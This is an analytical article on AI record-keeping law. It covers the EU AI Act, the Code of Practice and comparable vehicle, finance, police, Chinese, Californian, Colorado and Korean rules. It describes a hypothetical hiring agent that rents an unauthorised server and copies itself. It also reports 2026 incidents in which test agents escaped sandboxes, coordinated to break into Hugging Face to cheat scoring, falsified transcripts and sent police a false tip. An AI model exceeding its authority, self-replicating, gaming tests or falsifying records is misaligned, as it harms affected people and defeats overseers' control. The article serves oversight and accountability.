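Article 13 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* requires the instructions for use to state the computing and hardware resources that the system needs and its expected lifetime. Annex IV also requires a description of the hardware on which the provider intends the system to run, and of the computing resources used to develop, train, test and validate it. This information doesn't show what a system actually uses in operation, but it gives a baseline for comparison. For example, if the instructions specify two servers, a log entry showing a third would reveal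 a departure from them.

### An agent that rents a third server

Suppose an employer runs a recruitment agent in its own cloud account, using another company's language model, and authorises the agent to use two servers. On 5 June 2028, 900 people apply for a trainee programme, and the two servers can't rank them all by the evening. The agent uses its access key to rent a third server, starts a copy of itself there and gives the copy 300 of the CVs.

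On Tuesday the employer finds that one scoring rule marks people down for career gaps, which puts many mothers at a disadvantage. Staff correct the rule on the two servers they know about. The copy keeps taking late applications and scores another 40 people under the old rule before somebody notices it on Friday.

The records would be spread across three companies.

| Record | What it could show | Who holds it | Do the logging articles require it? |
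|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a third server | Time, region and access key | Employer | Probably |
| Start of the copy | New instance, its parent and the CVs it received | Employer | Probably |
| The copy's rankings | 340 scores and the rule behind each | Employer, on the third server | Yes |
| Processor and memory readings | How busy each server was | Employer or cloud company | Only if load affected the results |
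| Requests to the language model | Text sent by the copy and the replies | Model company | No |
| Cloud account records and bill | Running time and cost of the server | Cloud company, with access for the employer | No |

The two entries marked "probably" depend on reading Article 12 to mean that unauthorised copying may result in a risk. This case supports that reading, since the copy treated 40 people unfairly after the employer thought it had fixed the problem. If every score carried an instance identifier, the employer could find those 40 people in minutes and rank them again. The vendor has none of these records unless the agent sends it logs.

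The table lists only events, so it omits the two-server limit, which is a setting. Without a record of that limit, a reader of the log would see three servers and could not tell that this was too many. The employer should therefore keep a dated copy of the agent's permissions and log any change to them.

How the agent made the copy also affects what the log contains. If it used a dedicated tool for renting servers, a log of tool calls would capture the request. If it typed commands into a general-purpose terminal, the log would need the text of each command, because an entry reading "command completed" would not show that the agent had made a copy.

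The copy's own log is the easiest to lose, because an administrator might delete the third server on Friday afternoon and erase the log stored on its disk. The employer controlled that log, so deleting it would breach Article 26(6), which requires the employer to keep Monday's entries until at least 5 December. The employer should disconnect the server, then copy the log before deleting the machine.

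The employer could have prevented most of this by setting its cloud account to refuse a third server, instead of relying on an instruction that the agent could ignore. Nannini and colleagues argue that restrictions on what an agent may do should be enforced outside the model. A refused request would also be worth logging, because it would show the employer that its agent had tried to exceed its authority.

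If the agent had instead rented the server through its own account and paid from a cryptocurrency wallet, the employer would hold only the first two records in the table. It could establish that a copy existed and which 300 CVs the copy had received on Monday. But the employer might never learn how the copy scored those CVs, or that it later scored another 40 people.

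## What records must developers of general-purpose models keep?

Article 12 of the AI Act covers only high-risk systems. Articles 51 to 56 regulate general-purpose models, and they do not require a developer to log each run of its model, even though the developer of the model behind a hiring agent may hold the fullest record of what the agent read and wrote. Developers must keep documents about the model and, if it is powerful enough, records of serious incidents. A developer that sells a hiring tool built on its own model must follow both sets of rules.

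### What every developer must document

Article 53(1)(a), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, requires the developer to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. The documentation covers how the developer trained and tested the model and how it performed in evaluations. The AI Office and national authorities can ask for it. Annex XI lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, its architecture and number of parameters, the data and computing power used in training, and its known or estimated energy consumption.

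This documentation describes the model as a whole. It might show that a model solved 70% of a set of security exercises, but not that it attacked a real company during one of them. Developers of free and open-source models don't have to write it unless the model poses systemic risk.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

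### Models with systemic risk

Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that they could harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society on a large scale. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses this risk. The Commission can also designate smaller models, and its AI Act Service Desk explains in an answer on agents that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. A model that can run software and work alone for hours may therefore come under the stricter rules even if a similar model that only answers questions does not.

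Recital 110 gives examples of systemic risks, including models that copy themselves or train other models, and models that use tools to interfere with critical infrastructure. Article 55(1)(b) requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A developer that tested whether its model could copy itself would have to describe the test and its results in the Annex XI documentation, but it wouldn't have to record each copy that the released model later made in a customer's cloud account.

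Article 55(1)(c) is the closest these rules come to a logging duty. It requires developers to keep track of, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents" without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This duty starts when an incident occurs, whereas Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to log from its first day of use.

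### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act doesn't specify what information is "relevant" or how much delay is "undue". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, specifies much of this. The Code is voluntary, but Article 55(2) lets developers rely on it to demonstrate compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it.

Signatories agree to monitor their models after release. The Code suggests methods such as user feedback, rewards for people who report faults, and logging of inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy. Logging is only one of these suggestions, so a signatory could rely on the others instead.

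The Code is more precise about incident reports. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm, and runs from the day the developer learns that its model was involved.

| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the removal of a model's weights | 5 days |
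| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports should cover the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the root cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the incident. A developer that had deleted the transcript of the run would struggle to provide those inputs and outputs.

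Signatories must keep their incident records for at least five years from the date of the incident or the document, whichever is later. They must keep the model's technical documentation, including earlier versions, until ten years after release. Both periods are far longer than the six-month minimum for a high-risk system's logs, but they apply to documents that staff compile, not to a record of everything the model did.

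The Code requires a developer's report to the AI Office on a model to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation done before release, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples would help an official understand what a test involved, but would be very unlikely to include a single run that went wrong among several thousand.

### What the Commission can demand

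Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation that developers must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The request must explain its purpose and set a deadline. This power covers transcripts, security logs and internal emails, if they still exist.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, either to assess compliance when the developer's information isn't enough or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. An evaluation can show what a model tends to do, but not what it did on an earlier date.

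The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Under Article 101, the 3% maximum also applies to incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to an information request. The equivalent maximum for a hiring tool under a national authority is 1%. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (KIberblick, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

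### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. The test environment was supposed to be sealed off from the internet. AI agents running the models escaped it and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

OpenAI invited outsiders to study what the agents had done. Wijk and Cotra of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a research organisation, spent six days at the company's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents, which were meant to be isolated from one another, had used an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

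The investigators' two main sources were a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts containing each agent's actions and its "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Together these showed how the agents divided the work and why they joined in. Most were looking for a way to cheat on the test and hoped the break-in would show them how its automatic scoring worked.

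Most transcripts were missing a small amount of activity, and individual actions had no timestamps, so the investigators had to estimate the times. They checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. More than 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified, though the falsifications the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. The investigators estimated that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the message board.

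The investigators also depended on OpenAI for access. The company set the dates and questions in scope, supplied the data and could redact non-public information from the report. For the first two visits, it provided only about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It supplied a much broader set after the investigators pointed out that the first was incomplete. They praised OpenAI's openness and were unusually frank about the limits of their report, but a less cooperative company could have refused to provide more than the first set.

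Anthropic began reviewing its own tests after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident.

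Anthropic published a third report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), on 9 October. It covers less serious cases, such as working around access restrictions and submitting a form on a real website. Some involved US government sites. In one case, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude sent a local police department a false tip about a homicide.

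### How long detection took

| Incident | When it happened | When the company identified it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | A security alert the day before, then a comparison with Hugging Face's findings |
| Claude models enter three organisations | April 2026 onwards | 24 July | A search of 141,006 test runs |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems | January 2026 | August | Staff were assembling transcripts for METR |

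OpenAI had earlier warnings. Its technical report on the incident describes a security alert on 27 June, which staff traced to the tests but did not consider a reason to stop them. After another alert on 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. Staff shut the service down and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

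OpenAI could have found the problem sooner by monitoring the transcripts. It now runs software that checks its models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, and it estimates that this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A rule that only required OpenAI to store the transcripts would not have led to earlier detection.

Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for longer. By the time it published the July report, the company had reached two of the three organisations involved, and neither had detected the intrusion. The incidents were therefore discovered only because of the transcripts. The search that found the first three incidents missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used software to pick out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and had Claude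 review those. The wider search found no other cases as serious.

The fourth incident is a good argument for keeping records longer than the minimum for high-risk systems. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after six months, those from the January run would have been gone by August.

Keeping the original transcripts also let Anthropic correct its first explanation. In July it reported that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew the stronger versions of that claim, after staff reran the models from various points in the transcripts and changed the evidence the models saw. They found that Claude Mythos 5, one of the models, usually carried on even when there were clearer signs that the targets were real. Staff could not have run this experiment from a written incident report alone, and the AI Office would need both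 the transcripts and access to the model to repeat it.

### Did the AI Act require any of these records?

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the whole Act until the model or system goes on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exclusion. Both companies were running tests, so they have a serious argument that the Act did not apply.

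The argument is strongest for the internal research model, which OpenAI never intended to release. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents in the OpenAI attack to it. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public. If it was available in the EU, testing it in July was not testing before release. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models treat everything a developer builds from one large training run as the same model, so it seems weak for OpenAI to reply that the version it tested had fewer safeguards than the one it sold. The guidelines could even cover the internal model, if it came from the same run as a released one.

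Anthropic runs tests of this kind before release, which brings them closer to the exclusion. But Article 55(1)(b) covers risks from the "development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. Once a model is on the market, its developer must assess those risks, and a break-in during testing is relevant to them. On this reading, the exclusion applies while the test is running, but the developer must still take the results into account later.

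The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies. The agents did act on real companies' systems, but neither company planned such a trial. Anthropic's case is a little closer because its test environment was connected to the internet from the start, but an accident still doesn't fit the definition well. Even if the exception did apply, it would only remove the exclusion, and the Commission would still have to find a specific duty that the company had broken.

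Even if the Act applied in full, it would have required few of the records that the investigators used.

| Record | What it showed | Would the Act or the Code require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of all test runs | What each agent did and the reasons it gave | No, only samples, plus the inputs and outputs behind a serious incident |
| Messages between agents | How the agents cooperated | Only as part of the record of a serious incident |
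| Security alerts | That something unusual was happening | Not expressly, though Article 55(1)(d) requires adequate cybersecurity |
| Test methods and overall results | What the developer was measuring | Yes, for a model on the market |

The companies had kept most of this evidence for their own purposes. Another developer could probably delete its test transcripts every month to save storage without breaching the Act, as long as it had not yet noticed an incident.

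A related weakness is that the Code's deadlines run from when a developer identifies an incident, however long ago it happened. Assuming that the break-ins were serious cybersecurity breaches within the Code's scope, OpenAI's first report was due by 25 July and Anthropic's by 29 July, five days after each company identified what had happened. Anthropic's deadline was no earlier even though its first incident had by then gone undiscovered for six months. A developer that searches its transcripts every week will therefore have more to report than one that never looks. Article 55's duty to keep track of incidents should discourage deliberate ignorance, but neither the Act nor the Code sets a deadline for finding an incident.

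It is also unclear whether a break-in of this kind counts as a "serious incident". Nobody died, and copying data from a company's servers is not obviously serious harm to property. The best argument that it does is probably that personal data was exposed, which could breach a law protecting fundamental rights. The Code supports a broader view, because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately. OpenAI seems to have chosen not to rely on a narrow reading, since it notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act, according to a report linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

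### The Commission's questions

The Commission first used its new powers in late August, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Euractiv attributes this account to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology.

*KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reported that by 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins. The AI Office had already seen documents the companies disclosed voluntarily but judged them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

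More detail emerged in November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that newer models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk describes this as a request for additional information. Stanciuc dates the requests to October, so the Commission may have sent the questions before they became public in November.

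The Commission has to ask companies how many incidents they have had, because developers must report only serious ones, not every unintended action. It therefore relies on each company's count, and Anthropic's rose from three to four within six weeks. Uuk summarises an open letter in which several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urge the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims itself.

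Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the matter say formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January. They believe the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Legal experts doubt that the Act covers the incidents, because both sets happened during testing. The companies could also object that the break-ins took place before 2 August 2026, when the power to impose fines began. That objection would be weaker for anything they failed to document or report after that date.

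## What do other laws require to be logged?

The AI Act lets providers decide most of what a high-risk system logs, and lets firms decide how to protect the logs and how long to keep them beyond six months. Laws on automated driving, share trading and police databases are more specific on at least one of these points. So are some recent laws on AI and online services, though several of those require firms to keep records without requiring software to write a log.

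### Automated driving

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake for long periods without further commands from the driver. The original text, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), came into force on 22 January 2021. UNECE is the UN's economic commission for Europe, which hosts the forum that writes international vehicle rules. According to UNECE's introduction to the regulation, the first version limited these systems to 60 km/h and to roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

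Every such car must have a "data storage system for automated driving". Section 8 of the regulation lists eleven events that it must record:

- activation of the system
- deactivation
- a demand that the driver take over
- reduction or suppression of the driver's input
- the start of an emergency manoeuvre
- the end of an emergency manoeuvre
- a signal that triggers the car's separate crash recorder
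- a detected collision
- a "minimum risk manoeuvre", in which the car slows down or stops because the driver has not taken over
- a severe failure of the lane-keeping system
- a severe failure of the vehicle

Each entry must identify the event and give its date and time, recorded to the second and accurate to within one second. For some events, it must also give a reason from a set list. For example, a demand that the driver take over can result from a planned event such as a motorway exit, an unplanned one such as roadworks, or a missing driver. The software version must also be identifiable. The log of a crash might look like this, with invented values:

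| Time | Event | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 14:03:10 | Demand that the driver take over | Unplanned event |
| 14:03:20 | Minimum risk manoeuvre begins | None needed |
| 14:03:24 | Detected collision | None needed |

An investigator could tell from three lines that the driver had ignored a warning for fourteen seconds and that the software was still driving when the car crashed. The investigator could not tell from them why the software failed to avoid the other car, because the list doesn't include camera images. That fits the list's purpose. According to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the drafting group wanted the data mainly to monitor safety and identify when the automated system was in control. Others could use the data to decide who was liable, but that was not the primary goal.

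The regulation requires adequate protection against manipulation of the data, such as erasure, but doesn't prescribe a method. The data must survive a crash as severe as those in standard impact tests, and investigators must be able to read it through a standard interface.

Under the regulation, the system overwrites the oldest entries first when its storage is full. A note to the text recommends room for 2,500 timestamps, which it equates with six months of use, or about fourteen a day. The regulation leaves retention to national law. In *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency asks manufacturers to specify the retention period and how to download the data. Germany's Road Traffic Act requires the data to be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. The AI Act has no similar extension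 for logs of a decision that turns out to have harmed someone.

When regulators extended the regulation to higher speeds and lane changes in 2022, they had to agree on extra events for the list, as the minutes of a later session on GlobalAutoRegs show. They also had to replace "procedure" with "manoeuvre" in the entry for an abandoned lane change. A lane change procedure begins when the car signals, but the manoeuvre begins only when a wheel reaches the lane marking, so a car that signals and then stays in its lane would not produce this entry.

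Cars that drive themselves in more situations will need to record more kinds of data. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) describes a UN working group that was defining the data for a planned regulation on automated driving systems in general. The EU has separate rules for fully automated vehicles in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022). The current consolidated version is dated 24 March 2026.

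### Finance

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires stockbrokers to keep many business records, whether a person or a program produced them. Rule 17a-3 specifies the records, including a ticket for each customer order, with its terms and the time the broker received it, and a daily record of all purchases and sales. Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep order tickets for three years and the daily record for six.

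For 25 years, Rule 17a-4 also required brokers who kept electronic records to store them in a "write once, read many" format, which prevents anyone from altering them. In the SEC's 2022 *Statement on Final Rule Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements*, its chair, Gary Gensler, compared this to burning a CD. The SEC (2022) amended the rule to let brokers choose between unalterable storage and a full audit trail of changes.

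According to WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers*, a law firm's summary, the audit trail must show when a record was created, changed or deleted and, if applicable, by whom. It must also allow the broker to recreate the original record. The words "if applicable" matter when an AI agent edits a record, because there may be no person to name. A careful broker would log the agent's identifier and the person who authorised it.

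The protection covers only final records that the rules require. According to WilmerHale, a broker needs an audit trail for the daily record of purchases and sales, but not for each update to the underlying information during the day. If a trading agent drafts twenty orders, discards nineteen and places one, the rule protects only the record of the placed order. The discarded drafts might explain why the agent chose that order, but the broker can delete them unless another rule requires it to keep them.

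Brokers must also keep a backup that meets the same technical requirements or, according to Davis Polk, another law firm, have other redundancy that works at least as well. When a regulator asks for records, the broker must produce them in a "reasonably usable electronic format", according to the SEC. The AI Act's logging articles have no equivalent requirement, so a vendor could give an authority millions of log lines in a format that only the vendor's own software can read. The authority could well consider that uncooperative, though.

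The records required by the EU's algorithmic trading rules are closer to an AI log. Article 17(2) of MiFID II, the EU's main directive on investment services, requires firms that use high-frequency trading algorithms to store accurate, time-ordered records of every order they place, including cancelled orders, and give them to the regulator on request. Delegated Regulation 2017/589 sets out the fields and requires firms to keep the records for five years. Trading venues must also keep order records. Their list of fields, as first adopted in Delegated Regulation 2017/580, includes one code for the person or algorithm that made the investment decision and another for the person or algorithm that executed it.

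Delegated Regulation 2017/565, another set of MiFID rules, requires firms to store records so that a regulator can easily see any correction and what the record contained before it. Firms must make any other alteration impossible. This has a similar effect to the SEC's audit trail, though the EU rules are less specific about how to achieve it.

None of these order records shows why the algorithm placed or cancelled an order. A regulator can see that algorithm 17 placed 400 orders in a second and cancelled 390 of them, which may be enough to suspect manipulation. To find out why, it has to ask the firm, and Article 17(2) lets it demand a description of the trading strategy and its limits.

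### Policing

Article 25 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive (Directive 2016/680) requires member states to make police forces and other criminal justice bodies log at least six operations on personal data in their automated systems: collection, alteration, consultation, disclosure, combination and erasure. Logs of consultation and disclosure must make it possible to establish when and why the operation took place. As far as possible, they must also identify the person who consulted or disclosed the data, and any recipient.

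Unlike the AI Act, the directive allows the logs to be used only for checking that the processing was lawful, self-monitoring, keeping the data secure and intact, and criminal proceedings. The police must show the logs to the data protection authority on request. Article 25 doesn't set a retention period, so national laws differ.

The duty to record a justification is the hardest part to make useful. The UK copied this duty into its own law but removed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The government argued that an officer who looks someone up improperly is unlikely to type in the real reason. The same problem affects an AI agent that writes its own explanation of an action. But a false reason can still help to prove misconduct, for example if an officer claims to be investigating a burglary that never happened.

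Member states could give systems set up before 6 May 2016 extra time to comply, until 2023 in most cases. They could extend this to 6 May 2026 at the latest if compliance would have seriously disrupted a particular system. A police database's age no longer exempts it from the duty. The AI Act, by contrast, exempts many older systems for as long as their design doesn't change significantly.

Police who use AI may have to follow both the AI Act and the Law Enforcement Directive. The AI Act's minimum log for face recognition records the faces that led to a match, while Article 25 of the directive covers access to personal data whether or not there was a match. If an officer opens three watchlist records after a match at a railway station, each consultation needs its own log entry. It is less clear whether the software "consults" the whole watchlist every time it compares a passing face against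 it.

### China's network logs and labelling rules

China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators, a broad term that includes companies providing online services, to monitor and record the operation of their networks and any security events. They must keep the relevant logs for at least six months, but the law does not list in detail what the logs must contain. An amendment in force since 1 January 2026 added an article on AI and raised some fines, but left the six-month minimum unchanged.

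The retention period is the same as in the AI Act, but the purpose is different. A network log might record that somebody signed in to a hiring tool from an unusual address at 03:00, but it doesn't have to record how the tool ranked an applicant.

China's measures on labelling AI-generated content, which took effect on 1 September 2025, contain a more specific logging duty. Services normally have to put a visible or audible label on content that could confuse the public. Under Article 9, a service may provide a version without this label if the user asks for one and their contract makes clear that the user is responsible for labelling. The service must then keep logs, including information about who received the content, for at least six months.

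Suppose an advertising agency asks for an unlabelled picture of a crowd, and the picture later circulates as a photograph of a real protest. The service's log could identify the agency as the recipient. The measures also require a hidden label in the file's metadata, containing the service's name or code and a content number. Unless someone has removed the metadata, this label could lead an investigator to the right log. The log may no longer exist if the investigation starts more than six months later.

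Article 9 is easy to apply because it concerns one event, supplying content without a visible label. This happens only when a user asks for it, so the service can identify each case.

### California, Colorado and South Korea

The California Civil Rights Council's employment regulations, in force since 1 October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for at least four years. The period runs from the creation of the record or the employment decision, whichever is later. The data includes the system's inputs, such as information about applicants, and its outputs. Once an employer learns of a complaint, it must preserve all relevant records until the case and any appeals are over.

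If the applicant rejected on 10 January 2028 had applied for a job covered by these rules, the employer would have to keep the records until at least 10 January 2032. The complaint nine months after the rejection would fall well within that period, and from then on the employer could not delete anything relevant. The minimum period under the AI Act would have ended in July 2028, before the complaint.

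California's rule requires employers to keep data but doesn't require vendors to build tools that log particular events. If the hiring tool never saves the facts it extracts from a CV, the employer has nothing to keep that would reveal a misread date. The AI Act does require the tool to be able to log, but it allows the logs to be deleted sooner than California's rule does.

On 14 May 2026 Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed Senate Bill 26-189, which repealed and replaced the state's 2024 AI Act before its main duties took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it. The new law applies to automated tools that materially influence decisions on matters such as jobs, housing, loans and education.

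The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires developers and deployers to keep records "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance". Developers must keep them for at least three years after creating them, and deployers for at least three years after each decision. Developers' records include version identifiers, lists of changes and notices of important updates, while deployers' records "may include" such things. Neither list includes inputs, scores or overrides.

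An employer probably needs to keep more than its notices to applicants and the tool's version number, though it could argue that these are enough. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the employer must describe in plain language what role the tool played. It must also offer human review, as far as commercially reasonable, by someone who considers the relevant evidence and doesn't simply default to the tool's output. The employer would find it hard to prove it had done any of this without the tool's score and a record of what the reviewer did with it.

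The 30-day rule would also have helped the rejected applicant directly. A Colorado employer would have had to send the description by 9 February 2028 and explain how to find out the tool's name and version and the sources of the personal data it used. The applicant could ask to correct factual errors, such as the misread years of experience, but not the score itself. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 firms generally get 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement if the attorney general thinks it can be fixed.

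South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It regulates "high-impact" AI, which includes some systems used in hiring and lending. According to the law firm Shin & Kim (2026), businesses must keep for five years the documents that confirm their safety measures. Staff write these documents about risk management, explanations and human supervision, so a firm could comply without keeping any logs.

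The government's guidelines, which aren't binding, go a little further. According to Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the developer's tasks include making sure that a system's outputs are stored and can be analysed. The guidelines don't appear to set a separate retention period for the outputs. The Ministry of Science and ICT can request the safety documents, carry out inspections and order corrections. It has promised at least a year without fines and, except in serious cases, without investigations.

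Korea also treats human review differently from the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems. Eichen explains that a system generally isn't high-impact if a person with proper authority substantively reviews its output and makes the final decision. An employer could therefore avoid the duties by saying that its recruiters do this. A log of how long they spent on each application and how often they disagreed with the tool would be the best evidence of whether they do, but the Act doesn't require an exempt employer to keep one.

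Korea's parliament amended the AI Basic Act in December 2025, and in May 2026 the ministry published a draft decree to implement the parts due to apply from 21 July. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) describes proposals on access to AI for disadvantaged groups and on public procurement. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's (2026) contents list for the amended act still has the duties for high-impact AI in Article 34.

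### The laws side by side

| Law | Who must log or keep records | Fixed list or purpose test | Retention | Protection against alteration | Who may inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers build in logging; providers and deployers keep the logs they control | Purpose test, with a fixed list for remote biometric identification | An appropriate period, at least 6 months | Not expressly required | Authorities, on a reasoned request to the provider |
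| UN Regulation 157 | Car manufacturers build in the recorder | Fixed list of events and fields | Left to national law | Adequate protection, method open | Left to national law |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Stockbrokers | Fixed list of business records | Mostly 3 or 6 years | Unalterable storage or a full audit trail | Securities regulators |
| EU algorithmic trading rules | High-frequency trading firms | Fixed list of order fields | 5 years | Corrections must be visible | Financial regulators |
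| EU Law Enforcement Directive, Article 25 | Police and other criminal justice bodies | Fixed list of six data operations | Left to national law | Not in Article 25; general security duties apply | Data protection authorities |
| China's Cybersecurity Law | Network operators | Broad categories | At least 6 months | General duty to prevent tampering with data | Cyberspace, telecoms and police authorities |
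| China's labelling measures, Article 9 | Services that supply content without a visible label | One fixed event | At least 6 months | Not specified in Article 9 | Cyberspace and other authorities |
| California employment rules | Employers | Broad category of data | At least 4 years, longer after a complaint | Not specified | Civil Rights Department |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers | Purpose test: proof of compliance | At least 3 years | Not specified | Attorney general |
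| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Developers and businesses that offer high-impact AI | Set subjects for documents, no list of events | 5 years | Not specified | Ministry of Science and ICT |

The AI Act is unusual in requiring logging across so many kinds of system, from hiring tools to medical devices, which partly explains why its text is vaguer than the rules for cars. Its short minimum retention period of six months is harder to explain. That may be long enough for cars, since people usually notice a crash at once, but discrimination in hiring can take much longer to discover, and California and Colorado both set retention periods of years for hiring.

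Keeping logs for longer increases the risk that someone will steal or misuse the personal data in them. Adopting California's rule on complaints would improve the AI Act with less of that risk. If firms had to keep a log once a person complained, they could still delete most logs after six months and would keep only those in dispute. This would not have saved the log in the January 2028 example, because the applicant complained too late, but it would protect people who complain within the six months. It also wouldn't require anyone to agree on a list of events.

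It is more surprising that most AI laws include no specific protection, because the financial rules show that legislators can require visible corrections without tying firms to one technology. The SEC stopped requiring a single format after 25 years, which is a good argument against naming a technology in the AI Act but not against requiring visible corrections.

### Would a fixed list work for AI agents?

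With a fixed list, a manufacturer knows what to build, a regulator can test whether each event produces an entry, and neither has to argue about what is "appropriate". The list in Regulation 157 works because a lane-keeping system can do only a few things that matter for deciding who was driving, and engineers could name nearly all of them in advance. When they added lane changes, they had time to amend the list.

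A general-purpose agent can acquire a new tool in an afternoon, and even its existing tools can be too broad for a list of events to log. With a terminal, for example, an agent can reformat a phone number, delete an applicant database or rent a server. Listing only "tool call" would not distinguish between these actions, and no list could name every harmful command.

The trading rules suggest that a law can specify exactly what to log if an agent can act in only a few ways, however complex its reasoning. A trading agent could read the news, run simulations and consult ten other agents, but it can trade on an exchange only by sending orders. Each order has a price, a quantity and a few other fields, so regulators can list the fields to log without knowing anything about the agent. An employer could similarly limit a recruitment agent to five functions: read an application, search the web,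 request a score, send an email and change a status. A fixed list of what to log would then be practical, but the agent would be less useful for unexpected tasks.

Article 25 of the Law Enforcement Directive takes another approach by listing operations on data rather than the features of a particular machine. The list would work fairly well for the recruitment agent that filled the warehouse job. Reading the CV is consultation, saving a passage from the theft article is collection, and changing the applicant's status to "withdrawn" is alteration. The list would cover all of these whichever tools the agent used.

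A logging rule limited to the six operations would miss one important event and include a trivial one. Giving an applicant a score of 38 out of 100 creates new information about that person, which doesn't clearly fall under any of the six. Reformatting a phone number is an alteration, so it would need an entry even though it doesn't affect the applicant. Legislators could add "evaluation" to the list and accept some trivial entries. They would probably also need to add spending money and starting other software, because an agent can do both without processing personal data.

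Any such list would still need a purpose test alongside it, because firms tend to treat a legal minimum as all they have to do. The AI Act already combines a list with a purpose test for remote biometric identification. Extending that approach to agents that evaluate people seems feasible, because those agents mostly do a few recognisable things to a person's file. Extending it to an agent that can do anything an office worker can do at a computer would be much harder.

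## Who may inspect the logs, and what limits their access?

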